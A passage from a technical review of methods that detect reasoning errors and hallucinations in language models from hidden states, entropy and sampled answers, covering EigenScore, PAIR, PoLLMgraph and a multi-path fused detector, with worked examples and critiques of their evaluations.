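and keeps the 16 directions with the largest eigenvalues. In these directions, wrong steps lie far from correct ones or vary more than they do. The researchers set $\alpha$, which controls the penalty on variation among correct steps, to 1.

The teacher describes each step by seven features. Suppose two numbers are enough, and five correct steps lie at equal distances on a line from (−2, 0) to (2, 0). The first wrong step then jumps to (2, 3):

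| Feature | Last correct step | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Position | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Distance from the centre | 2 | 3.61 |
| The same distance, relative to the median and spread for correct steps | 1 | 2.61 |
| Velocity (size of the latest move) | 1 | 3 |
| Acceleration (size of the change between the latest two moves) | 0 | 3.16 |
| Energy (squared velocity plus squared acceleration, averaged over three steps) | 1 | 7 |
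| Persistence (cosine similarity of the latest two moves) | 1 | 0 |

A small neural network turns these features into a probability that the step is wrong. The first step whose probability exceeds a threshold is the predicted first error.

Alvarez and Baheri connect the features to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. One of the distributions is a single point, so the cost is that point's weighted squared distance from the average correct transition, plus a constant. They prove that a threshold on this cost finds the first error with high probability if the error causes a large enough jump and correct steps rarely do. The guarantee weakens in long chains. If each correct step has a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold, the bound allows up to a 39 percent chance of a false alarm before an error at step 40.

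### What the teacher's labels give away

The teacher can't work as a detector because it needs the labels of the chain it is judging. Alvarez and Baheri say so, and treat its score as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states. But using the labels can create a difference between correct and wrong steps even when the hidden states contain none. Suppose the step vectors are independent random noise, with no information about correctness. If the centre is the mean of $n$ correct steps, their expected squared distance from it is proportional to $1 - 1/n$, while that of a wrong step is proportional to $1 + 1/n$. With four correct steps, the wrong step's expected squared distance is 67 percent larger.

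Gradual drift has a similar effect. The researchers count every step after the first error as wrong, so the correct steps always come first. If the vectors drift with the topic, later steps tend to move away from the centre even without an error.

The student avoids this problem because it receives only the raw step vectors. It is a BiLSTM, a recurrent neural network that processes a sequence in both directions, so it needs the finished chain. For each step, its training penalty combines the true label $y$ with the teacher's probability:

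$$\lambda\,\text{BCE}(y, p^S) + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_d^2\,\text{KL}(q^T \,\|\, q^S)$$

Here $p^S$ is the student's probability, and $q^T$ and $q^S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities softened with a temperature $\tau_d$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart $q^T$ and $q^S$ are.

The two most relevant datasets are ProcessBench and PRM800K, both collections of maths solutions with correctness labels for each step:

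| Method | ProcessBench, step AUROC | ProcessBench, first error found (%) | PRM800K, step AUROC | PRM800K, first error found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (uses labels) | 91.0 | 68.7 | 98.5 | 88.4 |
| Student | 75.0 | 34.4 | 99.8 | 92.9 |
| Linear probe | 67.8 | 24.4 | 91.3 | 68.8 |
| Token entropy | 57.1 | 46.3 | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| LLM-Check | 61.9 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 49.2 |

On ProcessBench, the student ranks steps better than the methods that don't use labels, but is worse than token entropy at finding the first error. On PRM800K, its score is almost perfect and exceeds the supposed upper bound set by the teacher. A score that high may mean that the label can be predicted from something other than the reasoning, such as a step's position in the chain.

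### Why the student fails on new models and datasets

The student works only under conditions close to those it was trained in. When Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested it on the same model, its AUROC was about 94 for each of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. On a different model, its AUROC was between 33.4 and 58.5. The teacher's AUROC stayed between 90.1 and 91.7 in every combination.

They use the teacher's margin, the smallest gap between any of its scores and the threshold, to explain the student's failure. If the student's error on every step is smaller than the margin, the student and teacher make the same decisions. Suppose the teacher's scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5. The margin is 0.1, so an error of 0.15 on the last step could lower its score to 0.45 and hide the mistake, even if the average error is small. This shows how the student can fail, but it doesn't predict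 that it will.

For new models, a simpler explanation is that Qwen and Llama can use different directions for the same information, like the two encoders of the bike-trip answers. There is then no reason to expect a student trained on one model to work on the other. The teacher has an advantage because it centres every new chain using that chain's own labels, so its stable scores are weak evidence that different models share the same signal.

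Different directions can't explain a failure on new datasets when the model stays the same. The student's AUROC on PRM800K fell from 99.8 to 51.3 when that dataset was held out of training, and it found the first error in only 9.7 percent of cases, presumably because it had learned features of the training datasets. The teacher's score also fell, from 91.0 to 59.2, when ProcessBench was held out. This result shows that having the labels doesn't guarantee a high score, and it undermines the claim that the teacher transfers well.

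### Changes in entropy are too noisy to judge single steps

Another way to look for a jump is to measure how the model's uncertainty about the next token changes. Wei and colleagues average the entropy of the next-token probabilities over each step to get $H_t$, and then compute the reduction from the previous step:

$$\Delta H_t = H_{t-1} - H_t$$

If four consecutive steps have average entropies of 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.6, the reductions from each step to the next are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. One might expect a wrong step to reduce uncertainty less than a correct one.

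Wei and colleagues tested this idea on about 2,500 ProcessBench problems, comparing correct steps with the first wrong step in each solution. Across five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 48.9 and 53.1, close to the 50 expected by chance. One likely reason is that entropy also rises when nothing is wrong, such as at the start of a new calculation. Subtracting one noisy number from another also adds their noise together.

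Over whole solutions, however, entropy fell further on average and ended lower in correct ones than in incorrect ones, although the fall was weaker for two Qwen3 models on two of the four sets of problems. One weakness of the comparison is that the tested models hadn't written the solutions, so the measurements show how predictable someone else's text was to them. Another is that Wei and colleagues didn't compare correct and incorrect solutions to the same question, so part of the difference could come from question difficulty.

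Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, avoid the first weakness by having each model generate its own chains. They summarise each of several uncertainty measures by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier trained on these summaries predicted whether the final answer was correct, with an AUROC of 73 to 81 on GSM8K and 52 to 80 on the logic benchmark PrOntoQA.

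They also show why peaks in uncertainty don't locate the error. In one problem about rolling a die, Qwen 3 calculated a ratio when it should have calculated a difference, and answered 200 percent instead of 25. Uncertainty peaked at the sentence where the model chose the ratio, but there were many other peaks, and the largest were at places such as the heading before the final answer.

### Turning hidden states into a few symbols

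If single steps are too noisy, a detector can simplify the hidden states and score the whole sequence. An early example is PoLLMgraph, from *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It compresses each token's hidden state to 1,024 numbers and assigns it to one of 250 clusters, so an answer becomes a sequence of cluster symbols $o_1, \dots, o_n$.

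The simpler version of PoLLMgraph uses a Markov model, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. It counts how often each symbol follows another in hallucinated answers ($y = 1$) and in correct ones ($y = 0$), and then computes

$$P(y \mid o_{1:n}) \;\propto\; P(y)\,P(o_1 \mid y)\prod_{t=2}^{n} P(o_t \mid o_{t-1}, y)$$

Suppose there are only four symbols, A to D, and an answer produces the sequence A, B, D, C. Hallucinated and correct answers are equally common and equally likely to start with A. The other probabilities are:

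| Transition | In correct answers | In hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B to D | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D to C | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.060 |

The probability of a hallucination is 0.060/(0.018 + 0.060), or 77 percent. Most of the evidence comes from the move from B to D, which is three times as common in hallucinated answers.

Using few symbols makes the counts reliable but discards detail. Four symbols allow 16 transitions, while 250 allow 62,500, most of which would never occur in a small labelled set. A transition missing from the correct examples has an estimated probability of zero, so unless the method adjusts for unseen transitions, a single occurrence would rule out a correct answer. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, more clusters generally gave better detection, so a four-symbol version would probably do badly.

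The stronger version, a hidden Markov model, adds a second layer of 100 unobserved states that explain the symbols. On TruthfulQA, it reached an AUROC of 83 to 88 with four models of 13 billion parameters, compared with 64 to 73 for the simpler version and at most 67 for earlier methods. On HaluEval, a set of questions with true and false answers, it scored 71 to 75. When trained on HaluEval and tested on TruthfulQA, it still scored 74 to 77.

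Zhu and colleagues attribute these results to the way internal states follow one another. However, when the stronger version scores an answer, it assumes that each unobserved state depends only on whether the answer is a hallucination, not on the previous state. The formula then becomes a product of one term per token, so the sequences A, B, D, C and D, A, C, B would get the same score. Although transitions help to define the states during training, how often certain states occur may therefore matter more than their order, at least in the short answers of these older models.

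## Comparing hidden states across paths for the same question

When a model has answered the same question several times, a detector can compare hidden states between paths as well as within one. One approach keeps a single vector per path and measures how spread out the vectors are. Another matches steps across paths and compares each step with its counterpart.

### EigenScore

*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces EigenScore, which measures the spread of hidden states across sampled answers to the same question. The method samples $K = 10$ answers at a temperature of 0.5 and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token from the model's middle layer. It doesn't use the reasoning steps, so it doesn't have to match them.

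The vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$ with $d$ rows. The method compares every pair of columns and summarises the results in one number:

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J Z, \qquad E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

Here $J$ subtracts from each vector the average of its own $d$ numbers, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. The small constant $\alpha = 0.001$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If all the answers have similar vectors, most eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is low. A high score means a high risk of hallucination.

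Suppose a model answers the question about Canada's capital three times, and every vector has length 1 after the subtraction:

| Sampled answers | Eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa three times, identical vectors | 3, 0, 0 | −4.24 |
| Ottawa twice with identical vectors, Toronto at a right angle | 2, 1, 0 | −2.07 |
| Three cities, all at right angles | 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |
| Ottawa three times in different words, similarity 0.95 | 2.9, 0.05, 0.05 | −1.63 |

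The last row shows a weakness of the score, since three rephrasings of the same answer look riskier than two exact copies of "Ottawa" and one "Toronto". This happens because the logarithm is very sensitive to small eigenvalues. Identical texts have identical vectors, so the score depends heavily on how often the model repeats itself word for word.

Chen and colleagues justify the formula as the entropy of a bell-shaped distribution of answer vectors. The formula matches that entropy only loosely, because the entropy depends on the spread around the average answer and $J$ doesn't subtract that average.

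On LLaMA-7B, an early open model, EigenScore had an AUROC of 76.5 to 82.7 on four question-answering datasets. It beat word overlap between the answers by 3 to 7 points on three of them and tied on TriviaQA. The results on reasoning models are much less even. Zhang and colleagues computed EigenScore from ordinary hidden states, as a baseline for the vectors they train themselves:

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
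|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.78 | 55.26 | 63.40 | 81.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.21 | 53.58 | 52.98 | 75.89 |

The MATH-500 scores are far above those of the answer-level sampling methods in the same study, which reached at most 59.15. With about 125 test problems, the random error is around four or five points, too small to explain the gap. But on GSM8K, semantic entropy did better with both models. Zhang and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of samples, from 1 to 11. With one sample, the score depends only on the length of a single vector, so it doesn't measure disagreement.

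The benchmark by Li and colleagues shows a similar difference between subjects. With five samples, EigenScore averaged 59.36 on question answering and 68.91 on maths for Qwen3-8B, and 59.84 and 81.99 for Qwen3-14B. But word overlap scored slightly higher than EigenScore in both subjects on all four models in the main comparison, so using hidden states gave no advantage over comparing the text. The benchmark may understate EigenScore's performance because it averages the vectors over all of an answer's tokens, which Chen and colleagues found to work less well than using the last token.

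LLM-Check's hidden score, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, applies a similar calculation to the tokens of a single response, so it can't measure disagreement between answers.

### Difficult questions and bad paths

EigenScore produces one number per question. If a model answers the bike-trip question with 25 miles on some paths and 40 on others, every path gets the same score. EigenScore can separate questions with consistent answers from those with varied ones, but it can't identify the correct path. Semantic entropy has the same limitation.

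Detectors that score each path separately can have this problem too, and the usual AUROC hides it. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One response to the second question is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC over all twenty responses is 90, but it is 50 within each question.

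He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, looked for this effect in probes on hidden states. They sampled 32 paths per question from four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained a linear probe to predict whether each path would end in the correct answer. The probe used four tokens about 15 percent of the way through the path. They then tested it on new questions, first by comparing paths from different questions and then by comparing only paths for the same question. BBH here refers to a logic task about the order of three objects. These are the average AUROC values over the four models:

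| Benchmark | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68 | 55 |
| MATH-500 | 66 | 51 |
| BBH | 72 | 52 |

The AUROC fell by 13 to 24 points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where it fell only from 63 to 62. Most of the probes' apparent skill therefore came from information about the question, such as its difficulty.

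A second experiment supports this reading. He and colleagues cut GSM8K paths short at various points, made the model answer immediately, and sampled 128 answers at each point. When paths were cut near the start, almost none of these answers were correct, yet a small neural network could predict from the hidden states whether the full path would succeed. Its predictions worsened as the path went on, then improved towards the end. He and colleagues suggest that information about the question fades as the model moves away from the prompt, while information about the answer builds up later.

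At the 15 percent point used in the first experiment, many of the mistakes that will ruin a path haven't happened yet, so no probe could be expected to rank the paths well. When He and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the four tokens just before the answer, the average AUROC within a question was 61 on GSM8K and 77 on the other two benchmarks. The results are therefore evidence against early probes and against relying on the usual AUROC, rather than against probes in general.

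A probe that recognises difficult questions can still help to flag hallucinations when a user sees only one answer to each question, because it identifies the questions the model tends to get wrong. But it also flags correct answers to hard questions and misses mistakes on easy ones. It is useless for choosing among several paths for the same question, because it gives them all about the same score.

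### The same difference in other confidence signals

In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had already found this problem with confidence scores. Their method weights each path's vote by the model's confidence in it, so the scores have to differ between paths for the same question. They compared several ways of obtaining the scores on nine models and four datasets. Asking the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 had the smallest calibration error, so the stated confidence matched the average accuracy most closely. But these ratings scored the correct path higher in only 52.2 percent of pairs from the same question.

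Using the probability the model assigned to the token "1" raised this to 62.3 percent but also increased the calibration error. On average, ten votes weighted by this probability were as accurate as 18.6 ordinary votes, compared with 11.1 for ten votes weighted by the plain 0-or-1 rating.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference in token probabilities. They tested five reasoning models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, using four measures of how strongly the model favoured its top tokens. In all 20 combinations of model and measure, the scores were better at identifying which questions the model tended to get right than which responses to a single question were correct. The comparison is somewhat unequal because only the test across questions averages scores over many responses. Averaging reduces noise, so it would favour that test even if each response carried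 equally good information about both.

Information about difficulty appeared early in the responses, while the weaker information about correctness was mostly near the end. Zhou and colleagues used the early scores to decide how many responses to sample and the late scores to weight the votes. Their method reached 79.54 percent accuracy, compared with 78.71 percent for an ordinary vote over 256 responses, and generated 17.6 percent as many tokens as that vote.

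### How PAIR matches steps

PAIR (Phase-Aligned Intra-question Reasoning) compares correct and incorrect paths for the same question at similar stages of the reasoning. He et al. designed it this way so that the differences it finds between paths don't come from the question.

The method first divides each path at markers such as "Step 2", numbered lists, "First" and "Next". It represents each step by averaging the final layer's hidden states over the four tokens before the next marker. For the last step, it uses the four tokens before a concluding phrase such as "therefore".

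Paths differ in their number of steps, so PAIR assigns every step to one of $K$ phases according to its relative position. $K$ is the most common number of steps in the training paths. In a path with $L$ steps, step $j$ belongs to phase

$$b_j = 1 + \text{round}\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{\max(L-1,\,1)}\right)$$

With $K = 5$, the steps of a three-step path fall in phases 1, 3 and 5, leaving phases 2 and 4 empty. The steps of a seven-step path fall in phases 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Both paths start in phase 1 and end in phase 5 despite their different lengths.

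Within each phase, PAIR pairs vectors $h^+$ from correct paths with vectors $h^-$ from incorrect paths for the same question. It keeps at most 128 pairs per question. After rescaling the vectors and reducing them to at most 128 numbers, it trains a linear scorer $s_b$ for each phase $b$, with weights $w_b$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_b = -\sum_{(h^+,\,h^-)} \log \sigma\big(s_b(h^+) - s_b(h^-)\big) + \lambda \lVert w_b \rVert^2$$

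A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the correct path scores 1 point more than the incorrect one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point less. The second term discourages large weights.

Only the difference between two scores matters, so anything that shifts both equally cancels out. If a hard question moves all its paths' vectors in the same direction, the scorer gains nothing from detecting that shift. Training therefore doesn't make scores comparable between questions, and a score of 2 might be high for one question and low for another. Flagging single answers requires comparable scores, but He and colleagues report only within-question results for PAIR.

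Some questions provide no training pairs because the model gets all 32 paths right or all 32 wrong. A self-consistent error that appears in every path is therefore missing from both the training data and the within-question test.

The labels are also rough in the early phases. Two paths for the bike-trip question might both first correctly note the 60-mile total and the first stop at mile 20. If only one goes on to reach 25 miles, PAIR treats its first step as better than the other's, although the two steps are equally good.

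### Ranking and selection results

He and colleagues tested the final-phase scorer in two ways. One was the within-question AUROC. The other was Best-of-32, in which the scorer picks one of 32 paths and the result is the share of questions where that path is correct. They compared it with four ordinary probes, which differ in the part of the path they use. These are averages over the four models:

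| Method | GSM8K, AUROC | MATH-500, AUROC | BBH, AUROC | GSM8K, Best-of-32 (%) | MATH-500, Best-of-32 (%) | BBH, Best-of-32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 25 percent of the way through | 59 | 57 | 56 | 84 | 61 | 86 |
| Probe on the third step | 59 | 57 | 56 | 76 | 60 | 83 |
| Probe on the step nearest 80 percent | 62 | 63 | 67 | 85 | 66 | 90 |
| Probe just before the answer | 61 | 77 | 77 | 79 | 71 | 93 |
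| PAIR, final phase | 76 | 82 | 82 | 88 | 73 | 96 |

PAIR had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and tied for the highest in another. It beat the probe just before the answer by an average of 15 points on GSM8K but only about 5 on the other two benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, the ordinary probe scored 83 and PAIR scored 77.

The ordinary probes were trained on one greedy path per question, whereas PAIR was trained on the sampled paths, which provide many more examples and resemble the paths in the test. This put the ordinary probes at a disadvantage, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from pairing paths within a question. Training an ordinary probe on the same 32 paths would help to answer this.

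The Best-of-32 comparison also lacks a majority vote, the obvious alternative once 32 paths have been generated. He and colleagues ran such a vote in a separate test on MMLU, without PAIR. The vote was correct on 75.0 percent of questions for Llama and 83.0 percent for Qwen3-4B, while at least one of the 32 paths was correct on 97.4 and 93.8 percent, respectively. They treat the difference as room for better selection. This overstates the possible improvement on multiple-choice questions, because 32 random guesses among four options would almost always include the right one.

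Most of PAIR's computing time goes to generating paths and storing their hidden states. A full set of paths for one model and benchmark took about 20 hours on an A100 graphics processor, while the scorers take little time to train.

### Evidence for the phases

The results above provide little evidence about whether matching steps by phase works, because the final phase always contains a path's last step, which can be identified without a method for matching the middle steps.

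He and colleagues offer three other pieces of evidence. The first is that scorers trained on later phases generally ranked paths better, whether the researchers divided each path into three, four, five or six phases. This shows that hidden states contain more information about the outcome as the path nears its end, but this would be true even if the phases grouped unrelated steps.

The second is the comparison between the probe on the third step and the probe on the step nearest 80 percent of the way through the path. The 80 percent probe did better by about 4 to 11 points on average. In a typical five-step path, however, the third step is in the middle and the 80 percent position is the fourth step, so the 80 percent probe may have done better simply because it came later.

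The third measures how well groups of steps match clusters of hidden states, using normalised mutual information, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Grouping steps by number gave 0.36, and grouping them by phase gave 0.53. But the first figure comes from greedy paths for different questions and the second from paths for the same question, so holding the question fixed could account for the improvement by itself. A cleaner test would use the same paths and ranking loss, and change only whether PAIR matched steps by number, by phase or at random.

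### A path that backtracks

Relative position is a poor guide to what a step does when a path makes a false start. Suppose one path for the bike-trip question takes seven steps, including a mistake that it later corrects, and another takes three steps and gets the answer wrong. With five phases, PAIR arranges them as follows:

| Phase | Path that ends in 25 (correct) | Path that ends in 40 (wrong) |
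|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes the total and the first stop | Notes the total and the first stop |
| 2 | Computes 60 − 20 = 40; notices that this is the distance to the end of the trip | No step |
| 3 | Starts again from the second stop, 15 miles before the end | Computes 60 − 20 = 40 |
| 4 | Places the second stop at mile 45; subtracts 20 to get 25 | No step |
| 5 | Concludes 25 | Concludes 40 |

The two paths make the same faulty subtraction, but it falls in phase 2 of one and phase 3 of the other, so PAIR never compares the two occurrences. In phase 3, PAIR compares a fresh start with a subtraction, and the scorer could learn to prefer one kind of step over another instead of correct reasoning over incorrect reasoning. In phase 2, the faulty subtraction counts as a good example whenever another path for the question has a step in that phase and ends in a wrong answer.

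The rules for finding steps can make this worse. "Wait" isn't among the listed markers, so a correction that starts with it may not count as a new step. If a path returns to "Step 2" after "Step 3", PAIR discards the second "Step 2" marker because the numbers would go backwards, and the correction becomes part of the preceding step. Dynamic time warping, which Kim and Lee applied to written steps, could match steps by content, but it can't go backwards either.

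### Changing the hidden states during generation

He and colleagues also used the scorers to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When a hidden state scored below a reference level for its phase, they pushed it in the direction that raised the score and then let the model continue. Accuracy rose from 79.3 to 84.6 percent on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 47.3 percent on MATH-500, and from 74.6 to 76.0 percent on BBH.

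These gains are based on few questions. The GSM8K percentages come from 150 questions, on which steering corrected 12 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones. If steering were equally likely to help or harm, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 8 percent of the time. On BBH, steering corrected 11 answers and spoiled 10.

Steering in the first phase alone produced the same accuracy on MATH-500 and BBH as steering in all five phases, and 83.3 percent on GSM8K. Steering in the fifth phase alone left accuracy unchanged on the two maths benchmarks and lowered it on BBH. An early change has more of the path left to affect, so this pattern doesn't contradict the better rankings in later phases. But almost all of the improvement came from the first phase, when every path is just beginning and the steps need hardly any matching. He and colleagues didn't test steering by the same amount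 in a random direction, which would show whether the learned direction matters.

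## Combining three reasoning paths with hidden states in one trained detector

EigenScore and PAIR compare hidden states only with other hidden states. Song and colleagues built a detector that also compares them with written reasoning, so its vectors come from different sources and may not be comparable in meaning. Instead of choosing a similarity formula in advance, they feed both kinds of vector into one neural network and train it on labelled answers, so it can learn whatever comparison helps separate true answers from false ones.

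They combine hidden-state probes with checks on the written reasoning because they believe each catches errors the other misses. In their account, probes catch factual errors but miss errors of logic, since a model can be confidently wrong about a calculation. Methods that check the written chain catch bad logic but do poorly on factual questions, where the reasoning may have no factual basis. In the bike-trip example, a checker could notice that "60 − 20 = 40" ignores the last 15 miles, but if a model writes that Toronto is the capital of Canada, there is no calculation to check.

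### Three prompts instead of repeated samples

The system collects three texts from the model it is testing. The first is a direct answer, and the second is an answer with a chain of thought. For the third, called reverse inference, the model receives its own direct answer and has to work out the question.

Song and colleagues describe this as multi-path reasoning, but they use three different prompts to produce the paths rather than sampling one prompt repeatedly. Comparing the paths therefore tests whether an answer holds up when the task changes. It can't provide a vote share or an entropy that estimates how often the model gives an answer under fixed conditions, because that requires repeated samples of the same prompt.

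Comparing the direct answer with the reasoned one can reveal a mistake that reasoning corrects. If the model answers 40 miles directly and 25 miles after reasoning, at least one answer is wrong, though the mismatch doesn't show which. Such mismatches can be common, since the accuracy gain in the pilot test by Cheng and colleagues means that reasoning changed more than a fifth of the model's answers. A trained detector could learn that a mismatch on a maths problem is usually evidence against the direct answer. The comparison misses a mistake if the same misconception produces the same wrong answer under both prompts.

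Reverse inference can reveal that an answer addresses a different question. In the HotpotQA example, one path replaced Robert Smith with William A. Smith. An answer that mentions William A. Smith would probably lead back to a question about him instead. But the method can't test whether an answer is true. "The capital of Canada is Toronto" is false, yet it leads back to the original question, "What is the capital of Canada?" A bare "25 miles" may not lead back to the original question even when it is correct, because thousands of questions have that answer.

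The third text also depends on the first, so the three aren't independent pieces of evidence. A mistaken direct answer shapes the inferred question.

### From written steps to a single vector

The next stage addresses what Song and colleagues call signal scarcity, the lack of comparable evidence in a single reasoning path. They split the chain of thought into segments and encode each one separately as a vector, producing a series of vectors to compare with the hidden states.

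The system then compresses the series into one vector, which undoes much of the benefit of dividing the chain into segments. If only the fourth of six segments contains an error, a plain average would dilute that segment, just as averaging over a step dilutes one wrong token. A learned compression could give important segments more weight, but it happens before the system combines the chain with the hidden states, so a conflict between the fourth segment and the hidden states can't affect the weights.

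One vector may still reflect the topic, the type of reasoning and perhaps the general quality of the chain. This could be enough to classify a whole answer, but it is a poor basis for locating the step that went wrong.

The remaining signals, including the hidden states, go through self-attention. This operation updates each vector with a weighted mix of the others, so the vector for one signal can come to reflect what the rest contain. A gate then controls how much of a signal passes to the next stage. In its usual form, a gate multiplies each entry of a vector by a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from its inputs:

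$$\tilde c = g \odot c, \qquad g = \sigma(W x + b)$$

Here $c$ is the vector to be scaled, $x$ is the input that controls the gate, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. With this kind of gate, a network could rely heavily on the chain for a maths problem and mostly ignore it for a trivia question.

### How cross-attention could match different vectors

Cross-attention is the part of the design that is meant to overcome the representational alignment barrier, the mismatch in meaning between the two kinds of vector. It takes queries from one source, and keys and values from another. In this system, the queries come from the other signals, including the hidden states, and the keys and values come from the chain. For a query vector $h_i$ and chain vectors $c_1, \dots, c_J$, standard cross-attention computes

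$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K c_j)/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{J}\exp\left((W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K c_l)/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_{ij}\,W_V c_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each query, and the output $o_i$ is a mix of the chain vectors in those proportions.

The learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ could correct the mismatch between the two encoders in the bike-trip example, whose vectors differ by a quarter turn. If $W_K$ turns encoder B's vectors back and $W_Q$ leaves encoder A's unchanged, the two vectors for "25 miles" match exactly, and A's vector for "40 miles" no longer matches B's vector for "25 miles". The network would have to learn such a turn using only labels for right and wrong answers, without labels for which segment corresponds to which hidden state.

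### A problem in the printed formulas

As printed, the chain supplies only one key, because the system has already compressed it into one vector. With $J = 1$, the top and bottom of the fraction are the same, so the weight is always 1:

$$\alpha_{i1} = 1, \qquad o_i = W_V c_1 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Suppose a chain had two vectors, and a query matched them with scores of 2 and 0 inside the exponentials. The weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. A query with scores of 0 and 2 would get the reverse, so the two queries would draw on different parts of the chain. With only one vector, the weight is 1 whether the score is 2 or −5, so every query receives the same output, whatever the hidden states contain.

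The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ therefore have no effect on the output, so training can't improve them or use them to correct the mismatch between the two encoders. Using several attention heads, which run the calculation in parallel with different matrices, wouldn't help because each would still have only one key.

The hidden states can then affect the result in only two ways. The first is through the gate, if it multiplies the chain's vector by numbers that depend on the hidden states. The classifier then receives some information about the hidden states, but only as changes in the size of the chain's entries. It can't distinguish an entry that was already small from one that the gate has shrunk.

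The second is a residual link, which adds a module's input back to its output. Such links are standard in attention networks, but the printed formulas don't include one. With it, the result for each query would be

$$h_i + W_V c_1$$

and the cross-attention would amount to adding the same chain vector to every other signal. A classifier can learn a lot from such a sum, including some mismatches if it is nonlinear. The design could therefore still work well as a detector. But the attention weights couldn't pick out the step that conflicts with the hidden states, which is what Song and colleagues say the module is for.

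Unlike the formulas, the paper's figure shows attention spread over many tokens of the chain. The weights would then vary, and the hidden states could select relevant parts of the reasoning. The figure and the formulas can't both describe the system that produced the results. A reader would have to check the code, which Song and colleagues link to, to find out how that system works.

An ablation, which removes one component at a time and measures the drop in score, is of limited use here because removing the hidden states could lower the score whether they act through the gate, a residual link or real attention. Replacing the cross-attention with plain addition, and changing nothing else, would be more informative. If the score stayed the same, the attention weights would have contributed nothing to it.

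### Training on difficult examples

A classifier turns the combined vector into a probability that the answer is a hallucination. Song and colleagues train it with focal loss, a variant of binary cross-entropy that reduces the influence of easy examples. If $p_t$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true label, the usual form is

$$\text{FL} = -\alpha_t\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ can give one class more weight, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the loss favours difficult examples. With $\alpha_t = 1$ and the common choice $\gamma = 2$, an example with $p_t = 0.9$ adds about 0.001 to the loss, and one with $p_t = 0.3$ adds 0.59. The difficult example counts about 560 times as much as the easy one, compared with 11 times under ordinary cross-entropy.

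Focal loss is useful if most answers are easy to classify and would otherwise dominate training, but it also increases the damage from wrong labels. When a judge model marks a correct answer as false, the classifier's prediction will often contradict the label, and focal loss then gives the mislabeled answer more weight, as it would a difficult example. Song and colleagues use two judges, so this should mostly happen when both make the same mistake.

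### The reported results

Song and colleagues tested the system on LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 84.03, 85.68 and 79.15 respectively. They report gains of 2.06 to 4.72 points over the best competing method, although some of the error ranges overlap.

The baselines for LLaMA-2-7B need a closer look. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, had already tested several detectors on that model, including a new one of their own. Five of their values reappear in the comparison by Song and colleagues, identical to two decimal places:

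| Method, on LLaMA-2-7B | TruthfulQA (AUROC) | TriviaQA (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 78.64 | 77.40 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 52.95 | 73.22 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.17 | |

These figures were probably copied, since a new run with new labels would almost certainly have changed them at least slightly. If so, the comparison ranks detectors that had to predict different labels, because the two papers decide differently which answers are true. Du and colleagues count an answer as truthful if its similarity to the reference is above 0.5 on BLEURT, a learned measure of text similarity. A wrong answer in nearly the same words as the reference could pass this test, whereas a judge model would probably reject it.

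HaloScope also learns without labels of right and wrong answers, while the combined detector is trained with them. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7B, the combined detector scored 82.42, 3.78 points more than HaloScope. Du and colleagues give 81.04 as the upper bound for their approach with supervision, which is 1.38 points below the combined detector. Their TruthfulQA test set had only about 204 questions, so the random error of an AUROC is around three points. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from having labels and little from combining signals.

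These concerns apply to LLaMA-2 on the two factual datasets. Du and colleagues did not test a Qwen model or use GSM8K, so the other baselines must come from elsewhere.

### The evidence that probes and chain checking fail on different tasks

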